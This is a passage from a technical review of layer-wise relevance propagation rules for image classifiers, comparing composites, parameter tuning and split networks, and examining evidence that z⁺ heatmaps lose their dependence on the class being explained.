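Composites clearly outperform the other methods on both measures on CaffeNet. On VGG-16, their advantage is smaller and depends on which composite is used. The composite with LRP-α1β0 does no better on μ_w than LRP-α2β1 applied to every layer, and it scores slightly worse on μ than LRP-α1β0 applied to every layer. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' conclusion that composites consistently outperform the other methods is therefore too strong for VGG-16, the deeper network.

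Used as the only rule, LRP-0 beats both αβ rules on CaffeNet but loses to both on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's decline to shattered gradients in the deeper network, which by their count has 21 layers to CaffeNet's 13. But the two networks were also tested on different images. The αβ rules tend to highlight every object in a picture, which hurts their results more on Pascal VOC, where images often contain other objects.

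Kohlbrenner and colleagues also compared heatmaps for a photograph of a cat and a dog. When they used one rule throughout the network, the maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" highlighted much the same areas, while the composites separated the two animals. Using the αβ rule in the upper layers removed this separation, but using it only in the lower layers removed noise and kept the animals separate. Extending the flat rule further up the network made the maps coarser, until they showed only the general region of each animal.

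### Rewriting the network before applying the rules

A composite assigns rules to layers, but the same function can be divided into layers in several ways. Suppose a convolution adds contributions of −3 and +1 from two inputs, and the batch normalisation after it multiplies the sum by −1, giving +2. The first input raised the final value by 3, and the second lowered it by 1. If relevance passes through the normalisation unchanged and LRP-α1β0 then handles the convolution, all of it goes to the second input, the only one with a positive contribution. Merging the two layers before applying the rule changes the contributions to +3 and −1, so the relevance correctly goes to the first input.

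Canonisation does this merging without changing any output of the network. For a convolution or fully connected layer with weights w and bias b, followed by batch normalisation with mean m, standard deviation s, scale g and shift h, the merged layer has

w′ = (g / s) · w and b′ = (g / s) · (b − m) + h

The standard deviation here includes the normalisation layer's own small constant. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, extended the technique to DenseNet, where a ReLU sits between the normalisation and the next convolution. They swap the normalisation and the ReLU, adjust the ReLU's threshold to keep the result the same, then merge the normalisation into the convolution.

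They tested four networks on images from 50 ImageNet classes, each with LRP-α1β0 in every layer (which they call excitation backprop) and with two composites. To measure faithfulness, they blurred regions in order of relevance and recorded the average fall in the class score. Canonisation improved faithfulness in eight of the twelve combinations of network and method, left it unchanged to two decimal places in three, and lowered it in one.

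DenseNet-121 gained most. Its faithfulness under LRP-α1β0 rose from 0.15 to 0.31, and its maps no longer concentrated on small groups of pixels. EfficientNet-B0 with the LRP-α2β1 composite was the exception, as its faithfulness fell from 0.29 to 0.20. A composite that works well for one architecture can therefore work poorly for another, even after canonisation.

The same experiment lets us compare the faithfulness of a composite with that of a single positive rule, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues did not do. The next table gives results after canonisation. Each pair lists LRP-α1β0 first, then a composite that uses LRP-ε in fully connected layers and z⁺ in convolutional ones. The last column compares the map for the true class with the map for a random other class, where a value of 1 means the two are practically the same.

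| Network | Faithfulness | Share of relevance on the object | Similarity to another class's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36, 0.39 | 0.70, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29, 0.30 | 0.67, 0.69 | 0.97, 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.27, 0.30 | 0.72, 0.79 | 1.00, 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.31, 0.33 | 0.73, 0.77 | 0.89, 0.48 |

In every pair, the composite is slightly more faithful and its maps differ far more between classes. Three of these networks have only one fully connected layer, so the change in them comes mainly from the rule for that layer. This fits both the argument for a signed rule at the top and later evidence that maps made with z⁺ in every layer hardly depend on a network's upper layers.

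### How γ trades stability against sensitivity

Pahde and colleagues also searched for good values of γ at different depths. They divided the layers of VGG-13 into four groups: lower convolutional, middle convolutional, upper convolutional and fully connected. For each group they tried six values from 0 to 10, with and without canonisation, for a total of 2,592 settings.

The value in the lowest layers had the most effect on robustness, meaning how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. The value in the fully connected layers had the most effect on how much maps differed between classes. High values in the lowest layers gave less noisy maps and looked favourable for faithfulness, localisation and conciseness. But the best overall setting was different for each of these measures.

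Maeß and colleagues offer a theory of this trade-off. For one image, they put the maps for all the output classes side by side in a matrix R, with one column per class, and divide each column by its sum. They then compute the matrix's singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly it can amplify signals in different directions. From these they define

stability = 1 / σ₁

sensitivity = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

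The largest singular value limits how much the explanation can amplify any combination of outputs. If all the other singular values are zero, the maps for all classes are the same up to scale. Maeß and colleagues multiply stability by sensitivity to get a combined score. An example with two classes and two pixels shows how the measures behave:

| Maps for the two classes | Stability | Sensitivity | Combined score |
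|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, −2) and (−2, 3) | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |

The first pair gives each class its own pixel and gets the best combined score. The third pair has the highest sensitivity only because its scores are large, so inflated maps can score well on sensitivity alone. The combined score corrects for size, but it would still be high if each class had an equally large map of unrelated noise, because the singular values would be nearly equal.

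To connect γ to stability, Maeß and colleagues write LRP as a product of matrices, one for each layer:

R = R⁽¹⁾ · R⁽²⁾ · … · R⁽ᴸ⁾

The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. If y is the relevance at the output and E(y) is the resulting map, then

‖E(y)‖₁ / ‖y‖₁ ≤ ‖R⁽¹⁾‖₁ · ‖R⁽²⁾‖₁ · … · ‖R⁽ᴸ⁾‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values for a vector and the largest column sum of absolute values for a matrix. Each factor is therefore the worst-neuron amplification described earlier, which shrinks as γ grows. If the negative contributions reach 90% of the positive ones at the worst neuron in each of six layers, the limit falls from about 47 million at γ = 0 to 7 million at γ = 0.04 and 28,000 at γ = 0.3.

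Raising γ made the maps for VGG-16 and the digit network more stable but less sensitive. Maeß and colleagues then looked for the best γ using three measures: their combined score; pixel removal, which tracks the class score while the most relevant 5% of pixels are removed; and entropy, which is low when relevance is concentrated in few pixels.

| Measure | Best γ, VGG-16 | Best γ, digit network |
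|---|---|---|
| Combined stability and sensitivity | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pixel removal | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Entropy | 0.3 | 0.10 |

Moderate values of γ score better than very small ones on all three measures, but on VGG-16 the best values differ between measures by a factor of more than seven. The standard value of 0.25 is close to the best values for pixel removal and entropy, but also to the setting at which the VGG-16 maps distinguished less well between classes.

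The best method also depends on the measure. On VGG-16, integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a black image, gets a slightly better combined score (1.26) than the best LRP setting (1.24), but pixel removal ranks the LRP setting higher. Maeß and colleagues therefore warn against drawing general conclusions from any single evaluation.

### Searching for parameters automatically

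A grid search becomes impractical when every layer has its own parameter. *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. It draws candidate settings from a normal distribution, scores the heatmaps they produce, shifts the distribution towards the best candidates, and repeats. It needs no gradients, and over many rounds it finds which parameter values work well together.

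Zhang and colleagues applied this to VGG-16. The main version used one type of rule throughout but let its parameter vary from layer to layer. For the αβ rule, the search chose α, which also fixes β. The search ran for up to 300 rounds, each testing 100 settings on a batch of 64 ImageNet images. They optimised for faithfulness (how well relevance predicts the effect of masking features), sparseness (how concentrated a map is) and the average change in a map when noise is added to the input.

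| Method | Faithfulness, higher is better | Sparseness, higher is better | Change under noise, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| LRP-ε, tuned by layer | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| LRP-αβ, tuned by layer | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The tuned αβ rule scores far better than LRP-0 on all three measures. Tuning ε made maps sparser and steadier but did not make them more faithful. The faithfulness scores should be treated with caution, however, because Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, yet report 1.46. The code must therefore compute something other than the printed formula.

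The comparison includes only one other LRP method, LRP-0, which is known to be noisy on VGG-16. Without a standard composite as a baseline, the results cannot show that the search improves on ordinary practice.

Zhang and colleagues also let the search choose a different type of rule for each layer, as a composite does. This did not consistently beat the αβ rule with tuned parameters. However, they report that the larger search was computationally demanding and difficult to tune, so it may have missed good combinations, and the result is only weak evidence against composites. The tuned αβ rule also treats negative contributions differently from layer to layer, so it applies the basic idea of a composite within a single formula.

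### Splitting the network into two positive parts

Another approach changes the network so that a single rule may be enough. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split a trained ReLU network into two streams that contain no negative weights. The difference between the streams equals the original output. The method relies on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

Each layer's weights W are first separated into two non-negative parts, with W = W⁺ − W⁻. If the streams carry activations x⁺ and x⁻ from the layer below, the next layer computes

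z⁺ = W⁺x⁺ + W⁻x⁻ and z⁻ = W⁻x⁺ + W⁺x⁻

and passes on max(z⁺, z⁻) in the first stream and z⁻ in the second. For a neuron with contributions of +3 and −1, the streams carry 3 and 1, and their difference is the usual activation of 2. With contributions of +3 and −5, both streams carry 5. The difference is zero, as in the original network, but the streams still hold information about the inactive neuron.

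Because nothing cancels within a stream, the activations grow rapidly with depth. Zimmermann and Loho rescale them to keep them in range, and correct the difference between the streams so that it matches the original activations. They then apply LRP-ε in a version called SplitLRP, where a stabiliser as small as ε = 0.000001 is enough because there are no negative weights.

When applied to the original network, the z⁺ rule leaves out paths through two negative weights, where an input raises the output by reducing the activity of a neuron that would have lowered it. SplitLRP includes these paths because the split network turns them into positive ones. The drawback is that relevance starts from the class's value in the first stream rather than from the class score. If the streams end at 3 and 1, SplitLRP distributes 3, although the network's output is 2.

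Zimmermann and Loho compared SplitLRP with the γ rule at γ = 0.25 on 566 test images with outlined objects. They used a separate set of 50 images to choose which layer's map to use for each method. "Peak on object" is the share of images in which the highest score falls on the object. "Pixel removal" measures how far the class score falls as the first 20% of pixels are removed, so a higher value is better. "Change under noise" is the largest change in a map under small perturbations.

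| Network and method | Peak on object | Pixel removal | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, SplitLRP | 0.871 | 1.47 | 0.28 |
| VGG-16, γ rule | 0.611 | 2.26 | 0.49 |
| VGG-16, random map | 0.458 | 1.59 | Not reported |
| ResNet-18, SplitLRP | 0.587 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-18, γ rule | 0.852 | 1.74 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-18, random map | 0.440 | 1.07 | Not reported |

(For VGG-16, the table shows the γ-rule layer with the better result for pixel removal. A different layer raises its share of peaks on the object to 0.680.)

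On VGG-16, SplitLRP finds the object more often and is steadier, but it does much worse on pixel removal. On ResNet-18, it does worse on every measure. According to the abstract, both of the paper's main methods improve on the state of the art for both networks, but these numbers do not support that claim for SplitLRP. SplitCAM has the strongest results, but it combines activations with modified gradients and is not a form of LRP.

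SplitLRP scores below a random map on pixel removal, though the test may be part of the reason. Removing scattered pixels damages the texture of the whole image, while using a smooth map removes one compact region. Grad-CAM++, which also produces smooth maps, scores only 1.25 on VGG-16.

### Choosing rules by appearance or by measurement

Composites require the user to choose a rule for each layer, the values of ε and γ, and the depth at which to switch rules. A user who tries several combinations and keeps the clearest heatmap may be selecting for appearance. Kohlbrenner and colleagues acknowledge that the practice had developed from human observation alone. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody had rigorously validated the usual reasons for placing LRP-0 and LRP-ε at particular depths.

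Choosing rules by how the heatmap looks could defeat the purpose of the explanation. Samek and colleagues mention a competition-winning classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the picture. The correct heatmap for such a network highlights the tag, but a user who expects to see a horse might reject it as noise and adjust the rules until the animal stands out. Choosing rules by localisation has the same weakness, because relevance on the object raises the score whether or not the network used the object. The occlusion check by Kohlbrenner and colleagues shows that their networks relied mainly on the object on average, but it cannot rule out exceptions in individual images.

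Supporters can reply that users can choose rules with a faithfulness test instead of by eye. The test changes the image and measures the network's response, so a map that highlights the copyright tag would score well. Pahde and colleagues' faithfulness measurements support the general design of composites. On all four networks, a signed rule in the fully connected layers gave slightly better faithfulness than z⁺ in every layer, and a high γ in the lowest layers helped on VGG-13.

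The evidence for particular settings is much weaker. Faithfulness tests depend on how the experimenter removes pixels. Pahde and colleagues blur them, Maeß and colleagues fill them in from their surroundings, and Zimmermann and Loho replace them with the average colour. Each choice creates a different kind of unnatural image, and a parameter tuned for one test may not be best for another. None of these studies compares the exact four-rule composite of the 2019 chapter with other assignments of rules, so its values of 0.25 for ε and γ are reasonable defaults but have not been shown to be optimal.

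Users who tune a composite can at least fix the faithfulness test in advance, so that they don't choose a measure because it favours the map they like. They can also select the rules on one set of images and report results on another, as Zimmermann and Loho did when choosing layers. They need to repeat the selection for each architecture, because the LRP-α2β1 composite that worked on VGG-16 was the least faithful of the three methods on the canonised EfficientNet-B0.

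## Do the stable maps still depend on the predicted class?

The z⁺ rule gives stable maps in deep networks, but a map can be stable because it hardly depends on the class being explained. Suppose a photograph shows a zebra and an elephant. If the maps for "zebra" and "elephant" highlight the same pixels, neither can show why the network scored one class above the other.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied the usual Deep Taylor rules to three ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet (an early network with eight layers), VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each photograph, they made a map for each of the network's top three classes and a fourth map for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. The four maps looked almost the same. On VGG-16, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each covered both animals.

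Gu and colleagues attributed the similarity of the maps across classes to the ReLU and max-pooling layers. An inactive ReLU neuron receives no relevance, and a max-pooling neuron passes relevance only to its largest input. The image alone determines which neurons are inactive and which inputs are largest, so the same neurons can receive relevance whatever the class. But this doesn't explain how much relevance each neuron receives. Gradient × input follows the same active neurons and pooling choices, yet its maps differ between classes.

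### How repeated sharing erases the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced the problem to the arithmetic of the z⁺ rule. One layer of the rule is a matrix Z whose column j lists the shares that neuron j gives to the neurons below it. No share is negative, and each column adds up to 1. The relevance at the pixels is then a product of such matrices:

R(pixels) = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · R(output)

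For example, suppose a network has two neurons per layer and the same matrix in every layer, with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). The first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second. The second neuron passes 40% and 60% to the same two neurons. Class A's relevance starts entirely on the first neuron and class B's on the second.

| Layers passed | Map for class A | Map for class B | Difference at each neuron |
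|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.57247, 0.42753 | 0.57004, 0.42996 | 0.0024 |

The maps for the two classes both approach (0.571, 0.429), which depends on the matrix and not on the class. Each layer multiplies the difference between the maps by 0.3, so after five layers only 0.0024 of the difference is left. A conservation check would not detect this, because the total relevance is 1 in every row.

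This happens because, under the z⁺ rule, the map for a neuron is a weighted average of the maps for the neurons in the layer below, with the shares as weights. The maps in the next layer up are averages of those averages, and so on up to the classes. Each round of averaging makes the maps more alike, unless the neurons have entirely separate inputs.

With a signed rule, a neuron's map need not lie between the maps below it. For example, the columns of the matrix with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) also add up to 1, but the matrix doubles the difference between the classes at every layer, so after five layers the difference is 32 times the original. Non-negative shares that add up to 1 can never increase this difference, so they protect the z⁺ rule from exploding scores but also prevent it from restoring class information that earlier steps have lost.

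Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They consider an endless sequence of non-negative matrices that settles towards a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form

C = c · γᵀ

where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying C by any starting relevance v gives (γᵀv) · c, which is always the same pattern c, made stronger or weaker or reversed in sign. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, which removes even the difference in strength.

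The theorem describes a limit, but real networks have finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In simulations, Sixt and colleagues found that products of non-negative matrices converge exponentially fast. They also state that the z⁺ matrices of fully connected layers meet the theorem's conditions.

Relevance maps converge more slowly in convolutional layers because each neuron takes input from only a small region. Two distant neurons share no inputs, so their maps cannot merge until relevance has spread far enough for their regions to overlap. A convolution with a one-pixel filter never mixes locations, so the pattern across channels can converge at each location while the division of relevance between locations still depends on the class.

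Shortcuts in residual networks also slow the process. If half of the relevance bypasses each block and the block uses the matrix above, each block multiplies the difference by 0.65 instead of 0.3. After ResNet-50's 16 blocks, about 0.1% of the difference remains, or about 31% if 90% of the relevance takes the shortcut. Otsuki and colleagues' method for ResNet also uses only non-negative shares, so it could have the same problem. Their insertion and deletion scores could not detect it because they do not compare maps for different classes.

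### Tests on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small classifier with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10 images. They used 200 validation images and three tests. Two compare whole maps using structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images are that equals 1 when they are identical.

| Test | What changes | Result for the z⁺ rule |
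|---|---|---|
| Random logit | The class to explain, from the true one to a random one | SSIM very close to 1 |
| Parameter randomisation | The network's weights, from the last layer down to the first | SSIM close to 1 even after some convolutional layers are random |
| Cosine similarity convergence | The relevance at a high layer, replaced by random numbers | Cosine similarity of at least 0.99 near the input |

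In the random-logit test, methods whose maps do not converge had SSIM values between 0.4 and 0.8. In one VGG-16 example, the difference between the LRP-α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" was barely measurable. Pahde and colleagues' similarity scores, given earlier, are consistent with this.

The cosine test measures how much information is lost from layer to layer. Sixt and colleagues put two different sets of random numbers at a high layer, propagated both downwards, and measured the cosine of the angle between the results at each layer. A cosine of 1 means the two results point in the same direction, so the starting relevance no longer affects the pattern. They repeated this with five random vectors per image. On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the median cosine for LRP-α1β0 was already above 0.999999.

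In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed this cosine separately at each location. A high value therefore means that the pattern across channels has converged, but relevance could still move from one part of the image to another. The random-logit test compares complete maps, so it is more direct evidence of class insensitivity.

A little negative relevance does not prevent convergence. LRP-α2β1 also converged in these tests, although its matrices can contain negative entries, which the theorem does not cover. LRP-α5β4 converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. Large enough values of α and β prevented convergence, but the maps became noisy.

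The best evidence for the proposed cause comes from DeepLIFT, which propagates the differences between a network's activations for an input and those for a reference input. It computes positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other, and it was the only modified backpropagation method to pass the tests. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, leaving two separate chains, the method converged, as their theory predicted.

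Composites, which mix several rules, only delay convergence until relevance reaches the layers with a positive rule. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that the signed top layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map but not change the details within them. Such maps can therefore separate a cat from a dog on opposite sides of a photograph, but they cannot show which details of a single animal distinguish two similar breeds.

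### Subtracting a map for the other classes

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP, a remedy that keeps the z⁺ rule. It makes one map for the chosen class and another for its opposite, such as "zebra" and "everything except zebra", then subtracts the second from the first and sets negative values to zero. The second map starts with the same total relevance as the first, either divided equally among the other classes or propagated from the chosen class with the signs of the last layer's weights reversed.

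The subtraction removes the pattern that the maps share. On VGG-16, the contrastive maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each covered only the named animal. Gu and colleagues also explained eight neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer for a photograph of a toyshop. Ordinary LRP gave nearly the same map for all eight, so the differences between them disappeared in that one layer and the convolutional layers below it. The contrastive maps highlighted different toys, including a lion, a gorilla and a panda.

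The effect was measured on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by replacing a nine-by-nine-pixel patch at each map's highest point with average colours and recording how far the activation for the correct class fell.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
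| Guided Backprop | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The improvement over ordinary LRP is clear on AlexNet but small on VGG-16, where Guided Backprop does best. Yet Sixt and colleagues report that Guided Backprop's maps do not change when the last layer's weights are random, so doing well on this test is weak evidence of class sensitivity. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and any map that peaks on that object can do well.

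Another test counted a map as successful only when its most relevant area lay inside the object's bounding box. Both contrastive versions of LRP consistently did better than ordinary LRP, which supports the claim that subtraction removes relevance from other objects and the background.

Sixt and colleagues object that subtracting the maps does not stop them from converging. In the example with two neurons, subtracting the maps after five layers leaves 0.0024 on the first neuron, about a quarter of one percent of the relevance. Rescaling can make this difference clearly visible, but it also magnifies any error in the original maps. The scores in the contrastive map are also no longer shares of the class score, because both original maps have the same total and their difference adds up to zero before the negative values are removed.

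### The right object in a question-answering task

Defenders of the z⁺ rule cite a test in which its maps did follow what the network had to find. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and a good map should highlight the sphere. Each scene comes with several questions, so a method that highlights every object equally will do badly.

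The network was a 12-layer relation network, which compares pairs of locations in an image. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. For those correct answers, Arras and colleagues measured the share of each map's relevance that lay on the object the question was about, and the share that lay on any object.

| Method | On the object in question | On any object |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-α1β0 in hidden layers, zᴮ at the pixels | 0.85 | 0.96 |
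| LRP-α1β0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The Deep Taylor setup did best at finding the right object. A composite with LRP-ε in the last three layers did as well or slightly worse, and LRP-ε in every layer did very poorly. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same correct answers they used to evaluate it. They also tried ten ways of combining the three colour channels and kept the best for each method. For this measure, the best way usually involved squaring the relevance scores, which gives more weight to the strongest pixels. The exact figures are therefore optimistic, but every method had the same advantage.

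The pattern had already converged in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, and Gu and colleagues saw nearly identical maps on the eight-layer AlexNet. These results count against Arras and colleagues' suggestion that the convergence might become a serious problem only in networks with very many layers.

They also argued that researchers may expect too much class sensitivity from ordinary image classifiers. These networks detect an image's important features in the same way for every class, and only the output layer combines them into different scores, so similar maps for different classes should not be surprising. This is a fair point about a photograph of one object, but when an image contains both a zebra and an elephant, the output layer's weights determine which features count towards "zebra", and an explanation of that score should reflect those weights.

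Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, repeated the experiment to find out whether the maps depended on the answer as well as the question. Their relation network reached 93.47% accuracy, close to the 93.3% of the original. For 1,000 LRP-α1β0 maps, they changed either the answer to explain or the question:

- **A different answer:** they kept the image and question but explained a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere". The maps did not visibly change.
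- **A different question:** they kept the image but asked about something else. The maps highlighted other regions, and about ten times as many pixels changed by nearly the full range of the scale.

The network's design explains the result. Its convolutional layers produce an 8 × 8 grid of locations, which the network combines into all 4,096 pairs. It attaches a numerical summary of the question to each pair before further processing. Pairs that match the question can then produce stronger activations, and the z⁺ rule distributes relevance according to activations. The question therefore affects the map through the forward pass, even if the relevance propagated back from the chosen answer is no longer class-specific.

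The high localisation scores are therefore real, but they do not show that the map explains the answer. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone retrained the final layers to answer "sphere" where the correct answer is "cube", the map would not reveal the change.

Their test is weak because the evidence for "cube" and "sphere" lies on the same object, so even a perfectly class-sensitive method could highlight that object for both answers. The two maps should still differ in their details, such as which edges they emphasise, so the lack of visible change is a failure. But it is a less striking failure than identical maps for a zebra and an elephant standing in different places. Sixt and Landgraf also show the differences as a histogram and example maps, without an average for each comparison.

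### Whether randomising the network is a fair test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the test that randomises a network's weights from the top down. They had noticed that Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did badly on this test but clearly beat gradient methods when the experimenters blurred the most relevant regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the fall in the network's prediction.

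Part of the explanation is that noise lowers SSIM. Binder and colleagues prove that, for given averages and non-negative covariance, the expected SSIM between two maps is lowest when they are uncorrelated. Two maps of random noise would therefore pass the test very well. Gradient maps may likewise have low SSIM because of shattered gradients rather than because they are sensitive to the weights.

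Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no change to the layers above can make the grass relevant. In a residual network, shortcuts carry signals past the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals, and the LRP map barely changed. A faithful map should not change much when the scores remain so strongly correlated.

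Large activations also tend to remain important under random weights. Suppose two groups have the same number of neurons, and every activation in one group is at least ten times any activation in the other. If the random weights are normally distributed, as the paper assumes, and the stronger group contributes a positive amount to the next neuron, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Regions with strong activations are therefore likely to dominate the map before and after randomisation.

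These arguments show that researchers should not rank methods by how much their maps change under randomisation. They are weaker as a defence of the z⁺ rule. If they hold, the old and new maps should share some structure, but Sixt and colleagues found them almost identical on VGG-16, which has no shortcuts. Binder and colleagues also accept that a network's explanations should change when its weights do, and they allow the test as a yes-or-no check of whether they do.

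The paper does not address the random-logit test, which changes only the class. This test keeps the trained network, so the objections about random weights do not apply. The objection about noise does apply to the SSIM values of 0.4 to 0.8 for other methods, because noise could account for part of the difference between their maps, but it cannot explain a value close to 1.

The two results that Binder and colleagues found to conflict may also both be correct. Blurring tests usually use an explanation for only one class per image. A map of the features that activate the network most strongly can predict the effect of blurring them, even if the map would be the same for every class. Such a map can therefore show how much each region matters to the top prediction and still fail to explain why that class scored higher than another.

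### What the shared pattern contains

The rank-one result shows that the maps converge, but it doesn't explain why their shared pattern looks like an outline of the object. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, attribute this to the removal of negative terms during the backward pass. The neurons that an image activates have weights that point broadly in the same direction as the image. Without negative terms to cancel them, these weights add up to something that resembles the image.

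They prove this for a network with one hidden layer, random weights and sufficiently many neurons, where the rescaled map is approximately the input itself. Their account also covers Guided Backprop. The rank-one theorem does not, because Guided Backprop's backward pass is not a simple product of matrices.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that such maps represent the input information that a network uses, not a score for each input. Under this interpretation, positive maps can be useful without being sensitive to the class. But their theorem also implies that a map can look like the photograph even when the network has random weights and has learned nothing. A clear outline of an object is therefore not enough to show that a trained network relies on that object.

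## Does Taylor's theorem justify the rules?

DTD's rules have a better theoretical reputation than other LRP rules because they are derived from Taylor expansions. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) contrasts them with LRP rules that are "typically designed heuristically". Montavon and colleagues accepted that nobody can list every property a meaningful heatmap needs, and they relied on the derivation to supply those that conservation and positivity don't cover. If the Taylor expansions are invalid, the rules lose that support.

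Sixt and Landgraf examined the derivation in the same 2022 paper as their question-answering test and concluded that DTD either reduces to a gradient method or can justify any explanation.

### Linear regions

For a given input, each neuron in a ReLU network is either active or inactive. As long as no neuron switches, the network computes a linear function plus a constant, and its gradient stays the same. A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which this holds. The gradient can jump at the boundary between two regions.

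A first-order Taylor expansion is exact if the expansion point and the input lie in the same region. For example, take a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 3)

The function's slope is 0 below x = 1, 1 between 1 and 3, and 2 above 3. At x = 4 the output is 3 + 1 = 4. The table shows the results of expanding at different points. For the expansion at x = 1, we use the slope on the active side of the corner, as DTD does.

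| Expansion point | Output there | Slope there | Slope × distance to 4 | Estimate of f(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the expansion at 3.5 gives the right output, because only that point is in the same region as the input. But 3.5 is not a root, so the expansion leaves 3 of the 4 units of output unassigned. The region above x = 3 contains no root. Higher-order terms would not help, because all higher derivatives are zero inside each region.

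DTD requires biases to be zero or negative, which makes the all-zero input a root. But the gradient there can also be zero, as the last row shows, and the expansion then assigns no relevance. Sixt and Landgraf give a similar counterexample.

In a one-layer network, DTD avoids these problems by expanding each neuron separately. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* uses the fact that a ReLU neuron is linear wherever it is active. In the example, the first neuron has a relevance of 3 and a root at x = 1, and the second has a relevance of 1 and a root at x = 3. Both expansions are exact, and their results add up to 4. The difficulties begin when DTD repeats the expansion through several layers.

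### Repeating the expansion through a deep network

Sixt and Landgraf prove four propositions about this repetition. The first is that it does not allow DTD to use root points outside the network's own linear region. The proof works down from the output, where relevance is the output itself and the region of admissible root points is the same as the linear region. At each lower layer, a root point must also be valid for the relevance function above it, so the admissible region can shrink but cannot grow.

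This result treats all the relevances in a layer as one function, but a single neuron's relevance can be linear over a wider area. In the example, the first neuron's expansion is exact even though its root at x = 1 lies outside the region above 3, so a root outside the network's region is not always an error. In a deeper network, whether such a root is an error depends on how the neuron's relevance changes on the way to the root.

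The second proposition covers root points that stay fixed while the input varies slightly. In that case, DTD gives

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ∇f is the gradient of the explained output and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If x̃ is zero and has no relevance, this is gradient × input. The proof applies the product rule to each layer's relevance, which is a slope multiplied by a distance from the root. The slope is constant within a region, and the root does not move, so only the layer's own derivative remains. The chain rule then combines these derivatives into the network's gradient.

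The proposition extends the known equivalence between LRP-0 and gradient × input to other fixed roots. With fixed roots, the resulting map depends directly on the gradient, whereas DTD was meant to find something more stable. Fixed roots would otherwise be a natural choice, since a user could find one for each region and reuse it.

The third proposition concerns root points that move with the input, as they do under most DTD rules. The product rule then adds a term for how fast the root moves. The theory does not limit this term, so Sixt and Landgraf argue that a suitable choice of roots can produce any explanation.

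This can happen in a small network. Suppose inputs x₁ and x₂ both equal 2, and each passes unchanged through its own hidden neuron, h₁ or h₂. The output is max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 2), which is 2. In the top layer, the root (1, 1) gives each hidden neuron a relevance of 1.

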